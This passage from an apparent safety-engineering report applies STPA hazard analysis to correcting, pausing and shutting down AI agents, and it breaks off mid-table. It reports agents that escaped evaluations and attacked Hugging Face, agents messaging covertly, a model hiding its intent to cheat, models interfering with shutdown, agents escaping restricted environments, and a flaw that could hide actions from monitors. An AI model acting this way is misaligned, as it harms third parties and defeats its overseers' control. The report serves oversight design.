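| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unexpected activity; on-call staff advise that the evaluation does not need to stop | Early detection |
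| July 5 | Another alert leads OpenAI to take an affected internal system offline | Early detection |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations | |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet | Action |
| July 9, 02:28 UTC | First action in Hugging Face's record | Action |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Action |
| July 13, 14:14 UTC | Last action in Hugging Face's record | Action |
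| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible | Notification |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate | Detection |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and starts containment | Notification |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | Notification |

Sources give different starting dates because they count different events. Fortune (2026) has the attack beginning on July 9, in line with Hugging Face's record, while METR dates the attack itself from July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says only that the company detected the attack "earlier this week". Its security team had cut network access by the time of the last recorded action, which suggests that detection came on Monday, July 13.

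OpenAI's July 19 alert came eleven days after the agents reached the internet and six days after their last recorded action at Hugging Face, too late for OpenAI to intervene in that attack. Hugging Face's response limited the intrusion but came too late to prevent it.

The attack was slower than "machine speed" suggests. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in just under 108 hours, an average of about 82 every half hour. According to noze, most of the work happened on one day. If that day had at least half the actions, it averaged at least 183 every half hour. Fortune reports that most of the actions failed, so the count measures activity more than damage. The agents' advantage came partly from working day and night and trying many paths at once. A 30-minute review would have been quick enough to interrupt a four-day attack if the reviewers had understood what they saw.

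The early warnings show that understanding was the larger problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know how significant those observations were. Counting from the start of the harmful action, detection was much faster if it means the first person seeing something odd than if it means the people who could stop the evaluations finding out.

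OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 might not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the agents involved came from runs that started on July 7 or later. The company would also have had to keep its evaluations stopped until it understood the earlier behavior.

Carrying out the shutdown also took time. By July 23, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models, but it found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not check the detection and response dates, because its investigation covered only the period up to July 13. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have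 since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

After an attack spread over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also used AI to analyze the attack in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to process the attack data, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers. It advises other organizations to have such a model ready before an incident, which would let them decide what to do sooner.

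### What each remedy costs

Developers can lengthen the time before harm becomes irreversible, shorten the time overseers take to respond, or limit how much harm the agent can do before they respond. To compare the trade-offs, suppose an agent performs 10 actions a minute for eight hours a day, and 48 of those 4,800 daily actions are irreversible. Suppose also that its overseers need 45 minutes to detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent.

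| Remedy | Benefit | Cost in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | At most 10 actions happen before the overseers can stop it, instead of 450 | The work takes 45 times as long |
| Hold each irreversible step for an hour | Overseers have at least an hour to cancel it | At five minutes per review, the 48 steps take four hours of staff time a day |
| Permissions that expire after an hour | Unneeded access ends even if nobody notices it | Eight renewals a day, and some tasks stop halfway |
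| Staged execution: 1 percent of records, then 10 percent, then all | A flaw that shows up in the first stage affects 1 percent of records | Two 45-minute pauses add an hour and a half to each change |
| Automatic stop | Detection and decision take seconds | With one false alarm per 1,000 actions, about five needless stops a day |

Slowing every action is the crudest remedy, because it delays 4,752 reversible actions to protect against 48 irreversible ones. Holding only the irreversible actions delays far fewer, but it requires a reliable way to recognize them. With either approach, if nobody uses the delay to review the actions, the harm still happens an hour later.

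Expiring permissions are a good way to prevent an agent from keeping access too long, because they work without anyone detecting the problem. They do little to prevent harm in the hour before they expire, when the agent can still perform 600 actions. They also fail if the agent has a stored credential that remains valid after the permission ends.

Staged execution works well for changes that engineers can divide, such as updating a million customer records, but not for publishing a password, since the first reader may be the one who misuses it. It also depends on the agent behaving the same way in every stage. A misaligned agent that recognized the first stage as a test could behave well until the last one.

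Automatic stops are the only remedy in the table that could have kept pace with Knight's software. Their main drawback is that stopping can itself cause damage. Carlucci and colleagues describe a stop that interrupts an operation after it has deleted the old data but before it has written the new, which leaves neither version usable. In another of their scenarios, an agent is stopped while it has exclusive access to a shared resource, so other systems can't use that resource afterward. Engineers can reduce both problems by designing operations that either finish completely or leave everything unchanged, but they have to do this before an emergency.

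OpenAI already uses a related safeguard in Codex, its coding product. Before an action that needs special permission runs, a second model reviews it and can block it or ask the user. In preliminary tests on recordings from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result is encouraging because a review before the action does not depend on the window. But OpenAI tested its own product, and the agents in the recordings were not trying to get past the reviewer.

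OpenAI is also building tools that let responders halt evaluations by type of agent, workload or task. These would make a halt faster to carry out, but they would not have changed the outcome on June 27, when staff received an alert and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

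## Unsafe control actions of the people who correct, pause and shut down agents

OpenAI's on-call staff were acting as controllers when they advised on June 27 that the evaluation did not need to stop, so STPA's four questions apply to their decision as much as to the agents' actions. Leveson and Thomas ask the same questions about a flight crew that can switch off an aircraft's brake control unit, the computer that runs Autobrake and the anti-skid system.

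| UCA type | The crew's Power Off command |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The crew does not switch off the unit when the brakes behave abnormally |
| Provided unsafely | The crew switches off the unit when it is working normally and the aircraft needs anti-skid braking |
| Wrong timing or order | The crew switches off the unit before automatic braking or anti-skid has finished its work |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because switching off happens at an instant |

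In two of the three unsafe control actions (UCAs), a crew switches off something it still needs. Stopping an AI agent can be dangerous for the same reason.

### Correct, pause and shut down

An overseer can usually correct or pause an agent as well as shut it down. *Correcting* an agent means changing its instructions, permissions or output while it keeps working. *Pausing* an agent stops it but saves its work so that it can continue. *Shutting down* an agent ends the run.

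Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records from an old system to a new one. Two hazards are enough for a table of the overseer's UCAs:

- **R:** An agent is changing patient records without adequate control.
- **S:** Staff cannot use the patient records they need.

The overseer is the source of every entry.

| UCA type | Correct | Pause | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not correct the agent when it is attaching test results to the wrong patients (R) | Does not pause the agent when an alert is unexplained and the agent is about to delete the old records (R) | Does not shut down the agent when it has ignored a pause and is still deleting records (R) |
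| Provided unsafely | Tells the agent to skip a check when the check has found real errors (R) | Pauses the agent when half of a ward's records are in each system and nurses need them (S) | Shuts down the agent when it is working normally and nobody can take over (S) |
| Wrong timing or order | Corrects the agent after it has deleted the originals (S) | Pauses the agent after it has deleted the only readable copy (S) | Shuts down the agent before saving the list of records it has moved (S) |
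| Wrong duration | Lifts a temporary limit on the agent's access before anyone has fixed the fault (R) | Ends the pause before anyone knows what caused the alert (R) | Keeps the transfer service off after the repair, when staff are waiting for records (S) |

Overseers can easily underrate the risk of a correction because it seems mild. In one experiment, OpenAI tried to correct a model by penalizing its written reasoning, but the model learned to hide its intention to cheat and kept cheating. After correcting an agent, an overseer therefore needs to check what it does as well as whether the visible problem is gone.

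If the agent is also making mistakes, the entry for pausing halfway through a ward fails Thomas's check for conflicts, because pausing and continuing both lead to a hazard. Engineers can avoid the conflict by having the agent move records in two-minute batches that either finish completely or leave the old records in place. A pause can then take effect at the end of the current batch. This can delay the pause by up to two minutes, so the overseer also needs an immediate stop for cases where that is too long.

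Resuming the agent too soon counts as a wrong duration here, or as wrong timing if the design has a separate Resume command. The mistake is tempting because a restarted agent may run for hours without trouble before it meets another record of the kind that caused the fault. A useful constraint is that the overseer must not resume the agent until someone has reproduced the fault and shown that the repair prevents it.

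### The shutdown rows in the two agent studies

Both STPA studies of frontier agents analyze shutdown. Mylius gives the developers who maintain the safeguards a shutdown command that stops the agent's whole deployment. Carlucci and colleagues give both the engineer and the oversight team a "Kill Instance" command that ends one running copy of the agent.

| UCA type | Safeguards team stops the deployment (Mylius) | Engineer kills an instance (Carlucci and colleagues) | Oversight team kills an instance (Carlucci and colleagues) |
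|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | When the agent is sending secret data out of the company | When the agent no longer responds to chat | When the agent is producing dangerous or harmful output |
| Provided unsafely | When no data has left | When the agent is operating normally | When the agent is operating normally |
| Wrong timing or order | After a delay following an attempt to send data out | Too late, after the agent has refused several commands; or too early, before it is clear that the agent is unresponsive | Too late, after the agent has produced harmful output |
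| Wrong duration | For too long after the team has investigated and acted | No entry | No entry |

The duration entries differ because a deployment can stay off for days, while killing one instance is instantaneous. Mylius considers only a shutdown that lasts too long. There is no entry for restarting the deployment before the investigation is complete, although that would bring back the original danger.

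The engineer's two timing entries leave a narrow window for killing the agent. Killing it after one ignored message may be too early, and killing it after several refusals is too late. The engineer needs a specific threshold, such as two ignored commands or five minutes without a response, and the company has to choose it in advance.

Carlucci and colleagues link the killing of a normally operating agent to two hazards: safeguards that do not match the model's abilities, and a task the agent has not been validated for. Stopping such an agent creates neither hazard. Their hazard list has no state like S above, in which people lack something they need because the agent stopped. This omission makes shutdown look safer than it is, even though their own loss scenarios include operations that a shutdown leaves half finished.

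They highlight two causes of the oversight team's late shutdown: *procedural delay* in the company's decision process and *missing or delayed feedback* to the team. The company can tell these apart by recording when the agent produced harmful output, when the warning reached the team, when a manager approved the shutdown, and when the team shut the agent down. Suppose the agent produces harmful output at 2:00 and the team shuts it down at 2:45. If the warning arrived at 2:40, the company should repair its alerts. If it arrived at 2:02 and a manager approved the shutdown at 2:44, faster alerts would save at most two minutes, and the company should let the on-call team act without approval.

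### Why leaving the agent running can look right

*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) extends STPA to explain why an unsafe action may seem appropriate to the person who takes it. The analyst replaces the simple controller with a model of a person and asks how that person chose the action, what they believed about the system and its surroundings, and how they came to believe it. France and Thomas demonstrated the extension on the Air France 447 accident, analyzing how pilots control an aircraft's pitch while recovering from a stall.

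An example in Thomas (2020), *STPA intro*, shows why this helps. In the final seconds before a crash, a pilot raised the aircraft's nose at low airspeed, believing that engine thrust was increasing or soon would because the autothrottle would activate and add power. The cockpit did not give the pilot adequate feedback about whether it would. Calling this "pilot error" explains very little, because raising the nose would have been reasonable if the extra thrust had been coming.

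The same questions suit an overseer who receives an alert about an agent and lets it continue. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Possible answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| How did the overseer choose? | Stopping the agent requires a director's approval, and a needless stop last month cost a day's work | Let the on-call person stop the agent, and do not penalize false alarms |
| What did the overseer believe about the agent's current state? | The agent had finished the risky part of its task | Show what the agent is doing now |
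| What did the overseer believe about how the agent behaves? | The agent cannot reach the internet from its test environment | Test that belief regularly |
| How did the overseer come to believe this? | The last twenty alerts of this kind were harmless | Record why staff closed each alert, and have someone else recheck a sample |

The extension also lets engineers compare designs before building them. France (2017) applied it to four versions of an automated parking system, with different levels of automation, to see how the design would affect the driver's behavior. Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, applied it to a safety pilot and listed the pilot's possible false beliefs separately for each UCA. An AI company could compare a design in which an engineer approves every command with one in which the engineer watches and interrupts.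 The engineer's likely mistake is approving a command without reading it in the first design and not noticing a problem in the second.

### Authority, dependence, pressure and quiet periods

An overseer with accurate beliefs also needs the power to act on them. Carlucci and colleagues found that published company documents describe an ability to pause or restrict a model, or to hand its work to a weaker trusted model or to people, but don't name anyone who holds that authority. The documents do name an executive safety team that may allow temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete. If employees don't know who can pause or restrict a model either, each person who sees a problem may assume that someone else is handling it. Carlucci and colleagues list this assumption as one cause of a failure to shut down a model.

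Mylius describes a scenario in which a safeguards team detects an agent trying to steal data, but an important research project needs the agent. Research leaders resist a shutdown, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. The team accepts a "controlled risk" and lets the agent finish the task under closer monitoring. The theft succeeds. The team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough, but this belief also lets everyone avoid a conflict, so correcting it alone might not change the decision. Mylius adds that the decision sets a precedent for putting business priorities ahead of security rules.

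The more a company depends on an agent, the more stopping it disrupts the company's work. If an agent handles all of a company's software releases and the engineers who used to do them have moved to other work, pausing it for a day means no releases that day, not even urgent fixes. Overseers will then wait for stronger evidence before they pause it. The company can limit the disruption by regularly rehearsing a day without the agent, which also shows whether the fallback works.

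Safeguards can also weaken because nothing has gone wrong. Carlucci and colleagues use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to describe how a company may remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, keep adding exceptions to its permissions, and leave its review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each of these choices is reasonable by itself, but they all reduce control.

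A period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an agent has completed n independent and similar runs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 300 such runs, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. This bound doesn't hold for an agent that behaves differently when it expects to get away with something, because its later runs are not similar to the earlier ones.

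After an earlier failure, overseers may make the opposite error and stop agents at the slightest doubt. Carlucci and colleagues point out that needless stops erode trust between controllers. People are then less likely to give or obey the next stop command, even when it is justified.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. This may be a better use of attention, but the figures don't measure whether they interrupted the right actions.

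Monitoring fails if it doesn't cover the place where the important activity happens. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI staff told a security conference that agents had exchanged notes for months on a message board that employees didn't know about. In a slightly different later account, OpenAI said that one internal team had noticed the communication in late May.

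OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when a limited group of staff used a model trained for long tasks. The company's existing tests, run before this use, had not caught them. Persistence helps such a model solve hard problems, but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted.

### When the agent does not follow a correct command

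When a correct stop command fails, the overseer has committed no UCA, so retraining the overseer would not help. The loss scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues list suggest where to look instead:

- The command never arrives because the connection to the agent is broken.
- It reaches a different copy of the agent, because the overseer confused two names on a screen.
- It asks the agent to close itself down, and an unresponsive agent never does.
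- It ends the agent but not the other programs the agent started.

An engineer who types "stop" and sees the agent continue has given a correct command that failed. What the engineer does next is a separate control action. If the engineer types "stop" five more times instead of cutting off the agent's access, not shutting it down is an unsafe control action. Carlucci and colleagues recommend ways of stopping an agent that do not depend on the agent itself, such as ending its process from the underlying infrastructure, disconnecting it from the network or revoking its credentials.

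Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, tested whether language models interfere with a shutdown while working on a task. It reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they told the model to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown without specifying which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they added a clear statement that the shutdown took priority, and the interference disappeared in the models they tested, including o3.

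Palisade's researchers replied with further experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Clearer instructions generally reduced interference, but some models still interfered when explicitly told not to, in up to 97 percent of runs. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the results, but not all. The experiments used 2025 models and simple tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

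The dispute matters because each explanation puts the fault in a different place. If the instruction was ambiguous, the overseer gave a poor command and should rewrite it. If the model understood the instruction and interfered anyway, the command was correct and the controlled process did not follow it. A company that cannot tell which explanation is true should both write clear instructions and build a shutdown that works whether or not the agent complies.

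### The training pauses of 2026

Companies can also pause the training that produces agents. OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times in 2026, and the table summarizes what the companies disclosed and what journalists reported. Pre-training, in the last row, is the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data.

| Company and time | What it paused | Reason given | What followed |
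|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed July 20 | Internal access to a model for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed | New evaluations based on those failures |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Use of frontier models in research computing clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack | Work resumed case by case, some of it only after changes |
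| OpenAI, two weeks, disclosed August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack, and early evidence of dangerous hacking ability in its coming model, Astra | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Anthropic, disclosed by early September | Some reinforcement learning | Agents under test had taken unauthorized actions on the internet | Temporary halt |
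| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet | Resumed after tests and repairs |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pre-training of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Still delayed in early December |

OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also changed the rule for future alerts. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so uncertainty now leads to a pause, which it did not in June.

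A simple calculation shows when this is sensible. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss if it is real and the agent keeps running, and C the cost of a needless pause. If a pause always prevents the loss, pausing is better on average when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L).

If a needless pause costs $50,000 and a real breach costs $5 million, the company should pause whenever the alert has more than about a 1 percent chance of being real, rather than wait for proof. If both cost the same, the threshold is 50 percent, and OpenAI's rule would stop too much work.

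The causes above help identify weak points in the rule. It pages three teams, so each may wait for another to act, and the research team bears much of the disruption from a pause. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing a concern, so an agent may have about an hour before anyone pauses it, which could exceed the intervention window for a fast agent. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it covers.

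*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's summer pause as a temporary halt to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a pause of several weeks, limited to higher-risk training environments. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

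### Did OpenAI resume too soon?

The September incident came about three weeks after that restart, so OpenAI may have ended its summer pauses too early. Or the two-week pause may have left out the relevant work, since it covered models intended for release and the incident involved a research model. A third possibility is a configuration error that no reasonable length of pause would have revealed. Each is a different UCA or cause, and the public accounts do not give enough detail about the faulty environment to choose between them.

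More is known about the second resumption. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which teams of its own agents tried to escape from restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

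That is much better evidence than a quiet period, because OpenAI was looking for failures. But finding many weaknesses in a few days also suggests that others remain, and "trivially" doesn't rule out routes that take effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the resumption on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had disclosed flaws found in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

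### A delay without an incident

Unlike the others, Anthropic's latest pause comes before the work starts. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* gives the delay as at least six weeks and adds that, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve later models. Delaying a run avoids the harm of interrupting one, and the 14-day wait gives staff time to find problems before the new model influences later ones.

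According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continue during the delay and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work on safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. In an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down enough to proceed safely.

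Commercial pressure affects these decisions even when companies do pause. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it called for common standards so that companies that test for longer do not lose ground to those that don't. A shared rule would reduce this pressure, which better alerts cannot do, because a company that paused would lose less ground to its competitors.

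Outsiders can see only the pauses that companies announce. They cannot count the alerts after which nobody paused anything, so they can fill in almost none of the "not provided" row, which may hold the most serious mistakes. To judge whether a pause came too late or ended too soon, they would need to know when someone with authority first had the relevant information and what conditions for resuming the company had set beforehand. Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. If it published its standard for that decision before January, outsiders could check the decision to resume against it.

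## How consistently analysts find unsafe control actions

Two reviewers with a company's full record of alerts and pauses might still classify the same decision differently. If the company paused an agent an hour after the damage became permanent, one reviewer could call the pause too late, while the other could argue that the company never made a useful pause. The categories help only if different analysts apply them similarly and find the dangers that matter. Most evidence on whether analysts do this with STPA comes from conventional systems.

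### STPA against fault trees and failure modes

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system, lists the ways each could fail and traces the effects.

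The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of seven and trained every group in all three methods. Each group then analyzed the software of a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each. The groups had two hours per analysis and wrote a shared list of safety requirements after each one. The researchers counted these requirements and sorted them into categories such as missing input or wrong output.

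| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement categories | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced significantly more requirements than either of the other methods and took significantly longer. The students found all three about equally easy to understand and use.

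Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of real dangers that a method finds. Their total includes only what the students reported, so a danger that every group missed doesn't lower any method's score. The three averages add up to 100 percent, as they would if the total were the three lists added together. The categories also came partly from Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have favored STPA.

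Some of STPA's advantage came from the extra time. On these averages, it produced only about 10 percent more requirements per minute than FMEA. The STPA groups used almost all of their two hours, so they might have found more with a longer session. The requirement counts come from a small sample of nine group reports, three for each method, although every group tried every method.

Comparisons on more realistic designs have had similar results but weaker controls. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a 2014 case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, an aviation safety process that includes fault trees and FMEA. On an aircraft's wheel brakes, STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 missed, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson created STPA, so an independent repetition would be valuable. In medicine, the *Systematic review of prospective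 hazard analysis in radiation therapy* notes that STPA and FMEA focus on different aspects of risk and can lead to different causes and remedies. A hospital that replaced one with the other might therefore gain some findings but lose others.

### Google's pilot

The five-month pilot that Mylius cites applied STPA to the reliability of Google's services. Google published the details in 2021 and claimed that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time. If each spent half their hours on it, it took about five months of one person's time, which is little work if the claim is right.

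The claim comes from the company that ran the pilot and concerns incidents that had already happened. To prevent them, engineers would have had to pick out the important defects from a long list of possible ones and fix them in time. A stronger test would give the original design documents to two teams of engineers who had never heard of the incidents, with one team using STPA and the other using the company's normal review.

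### Agreement between analysts

Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different control structures because analysts must use judgment to identify losses, set the system's boundary, decide what counts as a controller and group loss scenarios. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make such judgments checkable rather than eliminate them. Readers can then challenge the judgments in an analysis, but a company still needs to know how much the result would change with a different analyst.

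The most detailed figures are for CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), which applies STAMP to past accidents. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports workshops in which 30 safety practitioners analyzed a 2018 crash in Arizona, where an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The participants received a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributory factors. They matched each factor to a control or feedback channel and then chose the type of failure.

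| Comparison | Same channel | Same type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten experienced participants, compared with one another (median) | 61% | 56% |
| All 30 participants, compared with their own answers four weeks earlier (mean) | 66% | 43% |

The researchers had set 80 percent as the threshold for acceptable agreement. CAST still produced more agreement between analysts than the two other methods in the study. Participants did not have to find the factors or draw the control structure, so the study did not test the steps where Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts to differ. An earlier comparison of four independent analyses of South Korea's Sewol ferry disaster found a 65 percent overlap in the causes that analysts identified with CAST.

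In a workshop test, STPA's reliability and accuracy were both weak to moderate. It identified more risks than the two methods tested alongside it, but it was not significantly more reliable or accurate.

Combining several people's work may help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied another risk prediction method. Individual participants performed poorly, but their combined analyses were much more accurate, and an expert review suggested that some apparent false alarms were credible risks. However, according to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as correct findings. Combining lists is still a sensible way to search for UCAs, but less useful when a team must choose one type for an incident, because a longer list does not show which type is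 right.

### Language models as analysts

Language models make it cheap to repeat an analysis. In their hiking chatbot study, Hong and colleagues used one to suggest hazards for all 145 losses, which took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports how people rated a model's suggestions for an example from the *STPA Handbook*.

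| Rating | UCAs | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 (78%) | 49 (98%) |
| Correct but useless | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 5 (10%) | 0 |

The rating for loss scenarios seems too high. The published examples include an autopilot malfunction that brings two aircraft too close together and the structural failure of a wing. Neither explains why a brake controller would give or withhold a command, which is the purpose of a loss scenario. The ratings also measure only how many suggestions were good, not how many UCAs the model missed. The handbook is public, so the model may have learned the example in training, and an unpublished system would be a harder test.

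The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* partly prevents omissions. Its software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and UCA type, and the language model has to fill in each one or explain why it does not apply. The model therefore cannot skip a type. But the model also proposes the control structure, and if it leaves out a controller or a command, the software creates no entries for it. In one test, eight of a model's answers broke off partway, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". A reader who did not check the log could think the model had decided that those entries did not apply.

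Five language models produced lists of very different lengths for the same three systems: a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o averaged 45 UCAs per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. When four of the models repeated the analyses, their counts usually changed little, so a stable count from one model doesn't mean that another would produce a similar number.

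Both studies keep an engineer in the process. In the framework tested on the handbook example, the engineer reviews the model's UCAs and adds others before the model suggests causes. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too heavily on such tools, and that those without safety training may do a more superficial analysis. If engineers wrote a short list of UCAs before looking at the model's suggestions, they could compare the two to see what each had missed.

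### Why a longer list may not be a better one

The number of UCAs depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the commands. Suppose one team lists "delete data" as one command for a coding agent and finds four UCAs. A second team lists deleting files, folders and databases separately and finds twelve, which cover the same dangers. A third team finds only five, but one is that the agent sends customer data to an outside server, which the others missed. Ranking the teams by count would put the second first, although the third may have found the most important danger. The same problem affects comparisons between methods, such as Qi and colleagues' comparison of DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA.

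Repeated analyses can find similar numbers of UCAs but differ in content. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that analyzed its own design three times under each of five sets of instructions. The paper measures how consistently 29 safety principles appeared across the analyses using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Under the fullest instructions, the number of UCAs varied least, by 2.4 percent, but agreement on the principles was also lowest, at 0.54. Under another set, the number varied by 14.6 percent and agreement was 0.82.

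Counting the UCAs that two lists share is difficult because analysts word the same danger differently. An early version of the tool compared labels and reported total disagreement when two models had used different names for the same controller. Its replacement ignores common words such as "the", divides the number of words that two entries share by the number of different words in both, and counts a result above 0.4 as a possible match. By this rule, "agent deletes dataset team needs" and "agent removes data researchers use" do not match, because they share one word out of nine and score 0.11. A method that compares meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches. Word overlap can also produce false matches, since "provides Brake on landing" and "does not provide Brake on landing" share most of their words but belong to different UCA types.

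### No accident record to check against

A better measure would compare an analyst's predictions with what later goes wrong. Established services have records that help with this. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the findings of two predictive methods with risks that retrospective methods had identified. The study looked at a community clinic for patients who take drugs to prevent blood clots. Such a clinic repeats similar procedures many times, so its problems gradually become visible.

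Misaligned agents have no comparable record. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control is zero, and that tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to replace that rate. Smaller incidents have happened, including the attack on Hugging Face, but they are few, and the public knows mainly about those that companies disclosed. Companies also change their safeguards afterward, so the next agent works in a different system. If a predicted UCA has not occurred, it may be impossible, the safeguards may have prevented it, or it may not have happened yet.

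A wargame can reveal some of an analysis's omissions before a real attack occurs. In the drone exercise at Carnegie Mellon, an independent team devised 11 attacks that the defenders had not anticipated.

### A test of agreement

Researchers can measure agreement between analysts without an accident record. For *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues asked 125 safety professionals to classify 95 causes of real accidents, five for each of the scheme's 19 categories. A similar test for agents could work as follows.

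1. Researchers collect published agent incidents, including some in which the agent should have acted but did not. They remove any explanation of the agent's goal.
2. For each incident, they specify the hazard, the controller and the command that the teams must classify.
3. Several teams independently choose one of the four UCA types for each incident. Because an action often fits more than one type, all teams follow the same written rule for overlaps.
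4. The researchers calculate how much the teams agree beyond chance.

For two teams, they could use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of incidents on which the teams agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each team assigned types at random but used each type as often as it actually did. With more than two teams, the researchers could use Fleiss' kappa.

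The numbers below are invented. Two teams classify 40 incidents, with team A's choices in the rows and team B's in the columns.

| Team A \ Team B | Not provided | Provided unsafely | Wrong timing or order | Wrong duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not provided** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
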